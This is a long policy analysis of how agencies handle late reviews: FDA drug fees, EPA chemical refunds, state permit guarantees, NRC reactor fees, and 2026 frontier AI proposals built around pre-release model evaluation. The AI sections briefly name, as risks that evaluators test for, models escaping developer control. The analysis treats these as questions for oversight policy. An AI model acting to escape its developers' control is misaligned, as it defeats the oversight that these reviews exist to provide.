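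For a drug with nothing else wrong, this looks like a good trade, because three more months is much better than a rejection, a resubmission and up to six months of further review. It also spares patients part of the wait without rewarding a company for a dirty factory, since a clean one would have won approval on the original date. The risk is that an agency short of inspectors will inspect late and then use the extension to cover for it. Under the draft, the FDA intends to give at least 60 days' notice of an inspection, and to give that notice by the middle of the review, which partly addresses this risk.

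The draft would also have an outside contractor study how the FDA handles new drugs in the first round of review. The study would examine the reasons for complete response letters, missed goal dates and extensions, and whether some of them were avoidable. It is overdue, because the agency's reports to Congress have for years counted how many letters went out on time, which doesn't show whether a complete response letter was necessary or simply convenient.

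The fees also depend on Congress. The FDA's published plan would cut the application fee by 50%, or about $2.3 million at current rates, for companies that run at least one early trial in the United States. It would also limit the small-business waiver to American companies and charge half a fee when the maker of a rare-disease drug first seeks approval for a common disease. If total fee revenue stays fixed, other payers will have to make up for the discounts. The fee was created to fund reviewers, but it would then also encourage companies to run trials in the United States.

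If Congress doesn't act by the deadline, the FDA can't collect new fees. At the end of September 2025, its reserve would have covered roughly three months of fee-funded work, excluding about $78 million that Congress had not yet released for spending. After that, the agency would have to review drugs with less than a quarter of its usual budget. This threat gives the FDA a strong reason to take its goals seriously. It also means that if Congress is late, reviewers lose their jobs and applicants and their patients wait, though none of them caused the delay.

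## Chemicals, state permits and reactors: refunds, fee caps and outside reviewers

The FDA keeps a drug company's fee when the agency's review runs late, but the EPA has to refund the fee for a late review of a new chemical, at least in principle.

The refund rule is in section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that is new to the American market. Before 2016, a company could start production after 90 days if the EPA hadn't acted. In 2016 Congress ended this approval by default, as it had for drugs in 1962, but it also added a penalty for missing the new deadline.

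### From silence to a finding

Under the old rule, the EPA could stop a chemical only by finding an unreasonable risk and acting on it within the 90 days. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that the agency made formal findings on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the other 80%, which left companies free to sell those chemicals. Staff had presumably looked at most of them and seen no reason to continue, but they didn't have to explain in writing why a chemical was safe enough.

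The amendments, signed on June 22, 2016, require the EPA to make a finding on every notice. If it finds that a chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may start. If it lacks the information to judge, it must limit or ban the chemical by order, to the extent safety requires. Missing information therefore now counts against the chemical, as it counted against a drug in the first 60 days under the 1938 act.

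If the 90 days pass without a finding, the U.S. Code requires the EPA to "refund to the submitter all applicable fees". The agency must still make its finding, and the company must still wait for it. The EPA owes no refund if it certifies that the company left out required information or "otherwise unduly delayed the process". The EPA, which would lose the money, therefore decides, at least at first, who caused the delay.

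The EPA can also give itself up to 90 extra days for good cause. It must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the agency had used this power only once since 2016, in response to the government shutdown in early 2019.

### Review times since 2016

GAO found that the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its chemical reviews within 90 days. The table compares these with the agency's reviews of microbes, such as yeast or bacteria that a company wants to use to make fuel. Both kinds of review fall under the same section of the law, with the same deadline and refund.

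| Year the review ended | Chemicals: within 90 days | Chemicals: more than 180 days | Microbes: within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 97% |

In May 2022, 10% of the chemical notices filed in 2018 were still open.

Requiring a decision doesn't by itself seem to make reviews late, since EPA staff could keep up with microbe notices when there were few of them and most were easy. Between June 2016 and April 2025 the agency received 209 microbe notices, compared with 2,385 for chemicals. Of the microbes it had decided on by May 2022, it cleared nearly all without restrictions.

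Several other things changed along with the default, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the default's effect. The new law took effect the day it was signed, when several hundred chemicals were already under review (EPA, 2016). The EPA had to make about five times as many formal findings, while the program's appropriations stayed roughly level for six years. Congress also barred the agency from weighing costs when judging a chemical's risk.

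The same law required the EPA to evaluate chemicals already on the market, also on tight deadlines. In an October 2020 reorganization, the EPA permanently moved about 15% of its new-chemicals staff to that work. By June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors, who are needed for every full review.

The backlog lasted even though companies filed far fewer notices. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* shows an average of about 617 a year for new chemicals from 2010 to 2015, compared with 167 in 2024. The sharpest drop, from 371 to 178, came in the 2019 fiscal year, just after the fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023). Some companies may have filed early to avoid the increase, but filings never recovered.

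The public did get some benefit from the wait. By April 2025 the EPA had decided 1,801 notices under the new law, and in 57% of them it imposed restrictions or required testing first. The restrictions can include protective equipment for workers or limits on releases into water. Companies withdrew another 466 notices.

The cost to companies is harder to measure. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), representatives of 16 of 19 manufacturers described delays. Eleven said delays hurt their relations with customers, and six said delays favored competing older chemicals. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, and an EPA official agreed that this is sometimes true. When it is, the public loses from delay too. An environmental group responded that companies could shorten reviews by sending complete information, and that speed is the wrong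 way to judge a safety program.

### The voluntary pause

By the EPA's count, hardly any of these reviews were late. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day review period, and officials told GAO that they had obtained a suspension in almost every case that ran past 90 days. The agency searched six years of records for reviews that overran without a suspension and found 22, of which 20 were over by a week or less. It said the 22 were probably due to data entry errors.

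A company has reason to agree to a delay. If it refuses, the EPA has to decide with the information it has, and if the agency finds that information insufficient, it issues a restrictive order. Waiting another month for a decision without restrictions may look better, but by the second or third request the company has already lost most of the time it wanted to save.

Some pauses are fair because new information from a company can force the EPA to redo its work. The EPA studied 94 cases in which such information had made it revise its engineering assessment, and found that a single review may need reworking several times, which adds months. On April 1, 2025, the only day the count covers, the EPA had 427 notices open. In 136 of them, it was waiting for the company to provide information or sign an order. The EPA had to act next on the other 291, about two-thirds.

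### The refund that is seldom due

When the EPA proposed its new fees, it said it had no authority to refund them except when a company withdrew its notice. An industry coalition objected that the statute plainly required refunds for late reviews, according to *Inside EPA Quotes NCC*, by the chemicals law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The final 2018 rule included these refunds. But a voluntary suspension "pauses" the review period, as the National Law Review noted, so a company that agrees to one can't get a refund until the period resumes and expires.

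The EPA's 2024 fee rule raised the charge for a full notice to $37,000. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases Final TSCA Fees Rule*, the agency expected to refund about 11 notices in full each year, totaling $315,440, including notices it should never have charged for because the chemical turned out not to be new. By contrast, the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 chemicals under review on May 28, 2026, of which 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. The council lobbies for chemical companies, but its count is in line with the EPA's totals.

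If the EPA owed a refund on all 416 at $19,020 each, the fee before the 2024 increase, it would owe $7.9 million, ignoring small-business discounts. The agency expects to collect about $7.7 million a year from all its section 5 fees. The pause therefore spares the program refunds that could use up a year of this income.

It is hard to tell how much the EPA has refunded. Its inspector general's *Independent Audit of the EPA's Fiscal Years 2022 and 2021 (Restated)* accepted the fee fund's accounts except for earned and unearned revenue, where one would look for fees on unfinished reviews.

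### The backlog in 2025 and 2026

The backlog has barely changed. The EPA had 564 notices and exemption requests under review in April 2025. The total was 584 in January 2026 and 571 on June 1, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

Completed cases fell to 135 in the 2025 fiscal year from 165 the year before, according to Bergeson & Campbell. The 18 decisions on chemicals submitted that same year took less than six months on average, which the firm saw as a promising sign. That average proves little, because only notices that moved quickly could be submitted and decided within one fiscal year, and the slow ones from 2025 are still in the queue.

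The EPA did speed up one kind of review. Companies that make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can ask for an exemption, which the agency should decide within 30 days. Many requests had sat for months. In 2025 the EPA changed how staff evaluated them and worked through the overdue ones, and it says it did this with existing resources. Lynn Dekleva, the official who described the change in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, had earlier worked for the American Chemistry Council. Environmental groups had accused the first Trump administration of rubber-stamping new chemicals.

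The refund rule can't explain the faster reviews, whether or not they were careful enough, because the rule had been the same throughout the slow years. Management's priorities had changed.

The EPA's power to charge these fees was due to end on September 30, 2026. Congress held hearings on a broader reform early in the year but put it off as the elections approached, and extended the fees only to December 11 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

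### Pennsylvania's money-back guarantee

Pennsylvania's refund for late permits has a better reputation. In January 2023, his first month in office, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered state agencies to set standard processing times for their permits, licenses and certifications. His staff then reviewed them all for the first time and found 2,400 kinds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Shapiro administration launches ‘money-back guarantee’ for most permits, licenses in Pa* (2023). Since November 2023, applicants have been able to claim their fee back through a website called PAyback if the agency answers late.

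*Good Ideas Never Get Old*, from the Pennsylvania State Association of Township Supervisors, reports that the refund guarantee covers about 70% of permits and licenses. Some of the others have no fee to refund. The association also notes that Pennsylvania had a similar guarantee in the late 1990s, but only for environmental permits.

Four months after the launch, Al Schmidt, the head of the Department of State, told a Senate committee that his department had not paid any refunds. According to The Bradford Era's *Money-back guarantee for Pa. permits, licenses is working* (2024), the wait for a vehicle salesperson's license had dropped from 12 days to one, and the wait for a real estate broker's license from 15 days to seven.

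These are an official's figures for one department, and the agencies helped set their own deadlines. A department can avoid refunds by working quickly or by setting long deadlines. But the improvement looks real, and the threat of refunds can't explain all of it. If the department had promised a salesperson's license in two weeks, it would have owed no refunds at 12 days, so it would have gained nothing financially by getting down to one day. The state more likely got faster because somebody listed every permit, published a time for each and asked managers about them.

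These licenses are also easy to process. A clerk checks a form, a fee and perhaps a criminal record, and few applications raise novel questions.

### Florida's fee cuts by the day

If an agency must refund the whole fee on the first day it is late, it loses no more money by taking longer. Florida partly avoids this problem with building permits. Section 553.792 of the Florida Statutes sets deadlines for cities and counties, such as 30 business days for an ordinary house, counted from a complete application. For each business day a local government is late, it must cut the permit fee by 10% of the original amount. The fee is not cut if the applicant caused the delay, if the two sides agreed in writing to more time, or if the delay was due to something like a hurricane.

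Suppose the fee is $2,000 and the permit arrives four business days late. The city keeps $1,200. After ten business days it keeps nothing, and from then on it has the same reason as the EPA to work on files that can still earn a fee. The FDA's approvals dropped after a goal date for much the same reason. A smaller daily refund would give the city a reason to finish for longer, but it would lose less for each late day, and no schedule can take away more than the fee.

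Florida also requires local governments to spend building fees only on enforcing the building code, so a city that loses fees has less money for plan reviewers unless it draws on taxes or savings. Fee cuts may work well in a city with plenty of staff and poor work habits, but in a county that has just lost half its plan reviewers after a hurricane season, they would punish the office for a shortage and make it worse.

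### Outside reviewers in Texas

In Texas, an applicant can turn to an outside reviewer once a city or county is 15 days past its deadline for deciding on a development plan or permit. House Bill 14, a 2023 law, added this rule to the state's Local Government Code as chapter 247. The reviewer can be any licensed engineer, or someone who does this work for another local government and has the approval of the one that is late. The reviewer can't be the applicant or anyone whose own work is under review. The same rule covers late building inspections.

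The reviewer must apply the same rules the city would have applied and report the result to the city within 15 days of finishing. If either the city or the outside reviewer refuses a plan, the applicant can appeal to the city council. The plan counts as approved unless the council upholds the refusal by majority vote within 60 days. The law also forbids the city to ask applicants to waive their deadlines, which rules out the kind of voluntary pause that the EPA relies on.

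Texas already had a refund rule. A city normally has 45 days to grant or deny a building permit. It can get 30 more days by explaining the delay in writing, or it can agree on a later date with the applicant. If it misses the extended deadline, it must return the permit fees. This rule fits fairly well with the other law, which lets the applicant turn to an outside reviewer.

An outside reviewer adds capacity when an agency has run out of it, and the threat of bringing one in may matter to a city that wants to keep control of what gets built. Outside review suits building plans because the codes are detailed and thousands of engineers know them. The EPA would have trouble finding an outsider to finish a chemical review, because it uses its own models, compares a new substance with others whose identity is often a trade secret, and has struggled to recruit the specialists itself.

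The applicant picks the outside reviewer and normally pays the bill, so an engineer who wants repeat business has a reason to approve the design. Texas relies on licensing to discourage abuse, since an engineer who signs off on a dangerous design can lose the right to practice. Drawing reviewers at random from an approved list would be safer.

Pennsylvania chose a more cautious version in 2024. For certain environmental permits, applicants can pay for a review by an outside professional whom the state has already vetted, without waiting for the state to miss a deadline. The state's environmental department still makes the final decision, so the state remains responsible for the result, but an application can be delayed a second time at that stage.

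### Reactors and the hourly bill

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges a company that wants to build a reactor for the time its staff spend on the application, at $318 an hour under the 2025 fee schedule. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, introduced a lower rate for developers of advanced reactors, which the commission set at $148 an hour from October 2025. A review that takes 60,000 staff hours would cost $19.1 million at the full rate and $8.9 million at the lower one.

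The NRC as a whole gains little from a long review, although critics say that hourly billing rewards it financially for being slow. Each extra question does add hours to the applicant's bill, but Congress sets the commission's total budget and requires it to recover nearly all of that money from the industry. If the commission bills one applicant for more hours, it collects less through the annual fees that all operating reactors pay. The problem is that the commission also loses nothing from a long review, while the applicant pays for the extra hours and bears the cost of the delay.

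Before 2025 the commission worked to target schedules. A 2019 law required it to publish them, and to report to Congress if a safety review ran more than 180 days over. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the commission to replace the targets with fixed deadlines. The commission would have at most 18 months to decide on building and operating a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. Only a failure by the applicant can pause a deadline. The order also required the commission to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can collect. The commission had nine months to propose new rules and until November 23, 2026 to finish them.

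A missed deadline under this system still doesn't produce a license. The applicant keeps waiting, but stops paying.

The commission started moving faster well before those rules were due. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The staff planned to spend about 27 months on the safety review but finished it in about 18, in December 2025. The commissioners approved the construction permit in March 2026. The company still needs a separate license to operate the plant.

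The commission sped up without a binding fee cap. Its staff had a president demanding faster decisions, a Congress that had just told them to be more efficient, and a prominent applicant whose case was closely watched. It's hard to tell from one case whether the commission will review later reactors as quickly.

A cap would also put the cost on the wrong people, since the reviewers would be paid either way. If it stopped the bill at 40,000 hours in the example above, the applicant would save about $6.4 million at the full rate. The commission has to recover its budget, so it would add some of that to the annual fees of companies that already run reactors. Those fees have their own legal ceiling, and taxpayers would cover the rest.

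### Whose money is at stake

Losing money speeds up an agency only if the loss falls on someone who can reduce the delay. A reviewer can't hire colleagues and often can't choose which file to work on. A program manager can reorder the queue, as the EPA did with its low-volume exemptions, but usually can't raise the budget.

A penalty that comes out of the reviewers' own budget can make delays worse. If a government scientist costs $200,000 a year with benefits and support, $7.9 million in refunds would equal the cost of about 40 scientists, in an EPA chemicals office that had roughly 300 staff in 2022. With 40 fewer people, more reviews would run late the next year and the EPA would owe still more refunds. Officials who foresee this will protect their budget, and they could do so at no cost by asking for a voluntary pause or refusing the application on the last day.

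The refund does little for the applicant. A company that has built a plant to make a new chemical could lose far more than the $37,000 fee in a single week of waiting. Returning the fee is still fair, because the review the company paid for was late.

Three changes could make refunds work better. The money could come from the department's general budget instead of the review office's, so that the officials who decide on staffing feel the loss. The applicant could spend its refund on an approved outside reviewer, so that the penalty also pays for extra review capacity. The law could count a pause the agency requests as the agency's delay, so that an applicant could agree to wait without losing its refund.

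Even then, the refund might not affect the people most responsible for the delay. The EPA's chemicals program fell behind in large part because Congress multiplied its work in 2016 and left its appropriations almost flat for six years. Congress loses nothing when a review runs late, and the refund rule it wrote applies only to the agency.

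## What frontier AI proposals say about a missed deadline

When Congress rewrote chemicals law in 2016, it specified what the EPA owes a company whose review runs late. Those now drafting frontier AI laws have focused on who tests the models and who can block them. The plainest proposal for late reviews comes from a developer, OpenAI, which proposes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) letting a company release its model if the government's review runs past the deadline.

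Six proposals from June to December 2026 matter most. OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, and Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which relies on outside evaluators, on June 10. In the fall Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill, which Politico obtained and Bot Mutiny summarizes in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The other three come from members of Congress: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The newsletter Transformer compares the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of them was law by early December.

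In the table, "not stated" means the company left the point open in its own document. "None reported" means press accounts of a bill mention no rule.

| Proposal | When the clock starts | How long it runs | If the review is late | Who pays for it | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Not stated | Congress would decide | The developer may release | Taxpayers | Nobody; CAISI only recommends |
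| Anthropic's framework | No clock before release; risk reports every six months | Not stated | The developer is in violation | Government or a pooled fund | An agency, possibly only through a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None reported; evaluations are periodic | None reported | None reported | Developers may pay | The government, if the risk is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | None reported | Release needs approval, so the developer presumably waits | None reported | The government, by withholding approval |
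| Revised FRONTIER Act | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | The government |
| SAFE AI Act draft | None reported; tests come before internal use and before release | None reported | None reported | None reported | The Commerce Secretary |

### OpenAI: release without penalty

OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings with its response and decide whether to go ahead.

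Congress would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could "deploy without penalty".

OpenAI gives two reasons for the arrangement. It says compulsory testing should not discourage what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a series of improved versions and learns from how people use each one. It also says good evaluation needs several sources of expertise, so Congress should not make one institution the gatekeeper. A third reason follows from the plan, though OpenAI doesn't state it. If CAISI has no power to refuse a model, an open-ended review would in effect give it that power, since it could hold a model back indefinitely by never finishing.

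This makes the default less drastic than the one in the 1938 drug law, under which the FDA could refuse a drug but lost much of that power on day 60. CAISI would have no power to refuse a model, so even if it finished on time and concluded that a model was dangerous, the developer could release it the next day.

When CAISI runs out of time, though, the public may get no finding, and the finding is most of what restrains a developer under this plan. Few companies would want to launch a week after a government lab had publicly called their model unsafe. If CAISI publishes nothing, the company can truthfully tell its customers that it followed the law.

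OpenAI does not specify when the review period starts or address delay that the developer causes. Suppose the limit is 30 days and the developer's testing account doesn't work for the first ten. The reasons OpenAI lists for lateness seem to be problems on CAISI's side, but "other constraints" could also cover a broken account. Without a rule that the period starts only when the application is complete, the developer would keep its release date even though the testers had only 20 days.

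Another part of the blueprint might partly undo the "without penalty" promise. OpenAI wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had "a recognized safety evaluation". A company that released on day 31 with CAISI's work unfinished could then sell to everybody except federal agencies, unless a private assessor's report also counted as recognized. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two rules fit together. The combination might work well, because a developer that wanted federal customers would have a reason to help CAISI finish even after the deadline.

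### What happens when the reviewer is overloaded

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's plan provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The objection most relevant to late reviews is that the review requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI had too few staff for its workload, it would miss its deadlines, and developers would release models that the government had not finished testing.

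The small queue from the 2026 reviews shows how much the release rule matters. Suppose five developers each submit a model on the same day, CAISI has two test crews, and each model takes one crew 30 days. The rule could allow release after 30 days, allow release after 30 days plus one 30-day extension, or bar release until the review is done.

| Rule | Models with a finished review | Models released without one | Longest wait |
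|---|---|---|---|
| Release on day 30 | 2 | 3 | 30 days |
| One 30-day extension | 4 | 1 | 60 days |
| Wait for the review | 5 | 0 | 90 days |

The order of work matters as much as the rule. If the crews divided their time equally among all five models, each review would be 40% done on day 30 and 80% done on day 60, so under either of the first two rules all five models would go out without a finished review. CAISI would do better to finish reviewing the models that worried it most. Then only the models that seemed safest would go out by default, which is much easier to defend than it looks from the number of unreviewed models alone.

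The default also gives a company that expects a bad finding a reason to submit in the same week as its rivals, when its review is most likely to be unfinished at the deadline. The company could do this without hiding anything or sending documents late. Competing companies tend to launch at about the same time anyway, so nobody could prove that the timing was deliberate.

A time-limited extension is the obvious compromise. It gives the reviewer one more fixed period and tells the developer the last possible date. In the example, it doubles the number of finished reviews and makes each of the three waiting developers wait 30 more days. But a reviewer that can extend whenever it is busy has less need to hire. The FDA can move a drug's goal date by three months, but normally only after the company has sent major new data. An extension triggered by the reviewer's own backlog would be much easier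 to use routinely, and the nominal 30 days could become 60 for everybody.

OpenAI would partly address the overload problem by making the evaluations compulsory only after CAISI has enough experts and operational capacity. It would also limit the requirement to the most capable systems and set thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. These measures deal with the first year but not with later staff cuts like the FDA's in 2025.

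Khan raises a related problem with the sequence. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a federal system is in place. If Congress did that before CAISI had working test methods, the state rules would be gone and the federal review would be mostly nominal. Combined with release by default, this could leave a model with no finished review and no applicable state law. OpenAI's text does put the federal framework before the override, but Khan points out that an override clause is quick to write, whereas test methods take years to develop.

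Some of those methods don't exist yet. OpenAI wants CAISI to look at whether developers can keep control of a model and how much AI is speeding up its own development, but researchers have no agreed way to measure either. A reviewer that has to invent a test during the review is likely to miss its deadline, however many people it has.

### Anthropic: a rushed evaluation is the developer's problem

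Under Anthropic's June framework, the developer would bear the cost of an unfinished evaluation. Each large developer would have to publish a report on its models' risks at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company, test its most capable models and publish a review.

A government agency could then act against a developer for any of four violations:

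- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The reports or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could require limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents this as one possible approach and says governments might start with something lighter.

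Giving the evaluator too little time is therefore an offense even if the model turns out to be harmless. A developer gains nothing by handing over its model a week before the report is due and leaving the evaluator unable to finish, so it has good reason to start early and answer questions quickly. It lacks that incentive under OpenAI's default.

The drawback is that a developer can be in violation even when the evaluator caused the delay. Suppose the developer opens its systems on the first day and does everything else right, but the evaluator has taken on too many clients and can't finish. Holding the developer responsible is perhaps fair if it chose the evaluator, since it could have picked a better-staffed one. But Anthropic also suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies can't shop for a lenient one. A developer could then be in violation because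 of a slow evaluator it never chose.

The framework also sets no upper limit on review time. An evaluator who wants another month can always say that the work isn't finished, and the developer will find that hard to dispute. The agency would decide how much time is sufficient, so it would in effect set the deadline.

None of this would delay a particular launch, because the evaluations follow the six-month reports. A developer would publish its own test results when it released a stronger model, but the outside review might come months later. If a report came out in January and a new model in March, the next report and the outside evaluation of it might not appear until July or later. People using the model in the meantime would bear the risk of that delay, which is built into the schedule.

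Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency, chiefly by requiring it to sue for remedies instead of imposing them directly. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency might act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

This rule also covers a missed deadline, but the late party would be a judge. Federal courts already limit their own emergency orders this way. A restraining order that a judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. If a 14-day limit had applied to the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the department would have had to persuade a judge by June 26 or let the model return. The order lasted 18 days without a hearing.

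The lapse protects a company from an agency that acts on weak evidence and then stops responding. But a dangerous model could become available again because the court was too busy to rule in time. The agency would have perhaps two weeks to prove a technical case to a judge who had never seen a similar one, against a company that knew the model far better. Anthropic mentions fast-tracking these lawsuits as an alternative. Fast-tracking and the lapse would work better together, since a lapse is safe only if the court can reliably rule before it takes effect.

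### The October draft

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower than its framework. Bot Mutiny reports that the bill would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

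Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The reported terms include no other deadline, so the 72 hours would not have started for an evaluator that was worried but still testing after five months.

The draft also seems to drop a provision of June's framework that could lead to a ban on new releases if an evaluator did not have enough time. Under the draft, the government could block a model only for an imminent catastrophe, and an unfinished test is not evidence of one. A developer might still face a fine, but its launch would go ahead. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework, but the two differ on who loses when time runs out. The framework did say,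 however, that governments could begin with a lighter approach.

The draft is weaker than the framework on two other points. The framework suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators, but the draft asks them to register. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should do that only if it enacted federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. A bill that lets a launch go ahead after an unfinished evaluation is hard to reconcile with that condition.

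How evaluators are paid is also a problem. Developers could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the results. That prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an evaluator that annoys its client can still lose next year's contract. The framework's suggestion of a common industry fund deals with this much better.

### Earlier bills in Congress

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have required federal testing. A new office in the Commerce Department would have checked developers' safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats before release. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

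In the fall of 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a certain computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

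The Hawley-Blumenthal bill bans deployment by a developer that fails to take part in the program or withholds what the department asks for, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer that had handed everything over could therefore argue that it was free to release its model before the department finished. The department would use the results to write a plan for permanent rules, including certification and licensing, according to the text on congress.wiki. The senators thus proposed to decide about licenses after testing had shown how long a test takes. In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

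The House began 2026 with a softer approach. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, had only a voluntary program for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In September, Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but they also wanted to override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story. By December, all three leading bills included the power to block models, and none would override stronger state laws.

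### Three bills with the power to block

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The proposals mention no deadline for the approval. Even if there were one and the reviewer missed it, the developer would have to wait unless Congress specified another result. The MONITOR Act would then put most of the cost of a late review on developers and their customers, while the public would still get its review in every case.

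An approval system also lets officials refuse a model without admitting it, by delaying the review, so it matters who supervises the reviewers. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center's name is apparently a new one for CAISI. Reporting to the White House would not necessarily affect any test, but a developer that had waited 60 days for a license would have trouble finding out whether the delay came from a technical problem or White House pressure.

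Schiff and Trahan would both have private bodies, called independent verification organizations, do the testing. The government can add capacity by licensing more of them as the work grows, but they are also another party that can be late. The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, so a developer could not use it to hurry a private verifier. In a licensing system, an application might also wait twice, first for the verifier's report and then for the agency's decision on it.

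The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, gives the organizations that verify AI models a reason to be slow. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers, and would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. The listed grounds for revocation also include breaking the verifier's other duties but not slowness as such, so verifiers would have the same incentive to delay that FDA officials had for decades.

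The July version measures safety by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable goal but hard to meet by a deadline, because a verifier would have to estimate the chance of a rare disaster and the value of a product that nobody had used yet. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

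The July text also sets deadlines for the government. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules on licensing verifiers and to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Developers would have a year to publish those plans. If the Under Secretary took 14 months to set the requirements, developers would have to publish before they knew them. If the licensing rules were late, there would be no licensed verifiers, and so no assessments.

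The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the sponsors also promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models".

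Evaluators who already work on site should be late less often, because they would know the systems before the final version existed and could do much of the testing during training. But testing before internal use means a delay could come earlier. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so a company waiting for clearance would lose research time as well as sales. Neither the sponsors' November announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues settles whether a developer may go ahead if the evaluators haven't finished.

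Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is changing so fast, but it could also be useful. The 2016 chemicals law gave the EPA no such lead time, and its reviews of new chemicals never caught up. Eighteen months would be enough to hire and train many evaluators if Congress paid for them from the start. Without that money, CAISI would still begin with a backlog after the public had waited 18 months.

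### Money for the reviewers

The largest specific figure for CAISI comes from the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million per fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Authorization only permits the spending. Congress has to appropriate the money separately each year and often appropriates less. On June 25 the House science committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would put the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

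As a rough guide, five developers submitting four models each per year would make 20 reviews. If CAISI spent the whole $100 million on them, it would have $5 million for each, slightly more than the $4.6 million the FDA charges for a new drug application. It couldn't spend everything on reviews, because it would also write standards and answer to the rest of the government. Computing time is expensive, and the people who can do this work earn far more at the companies they would be testing.

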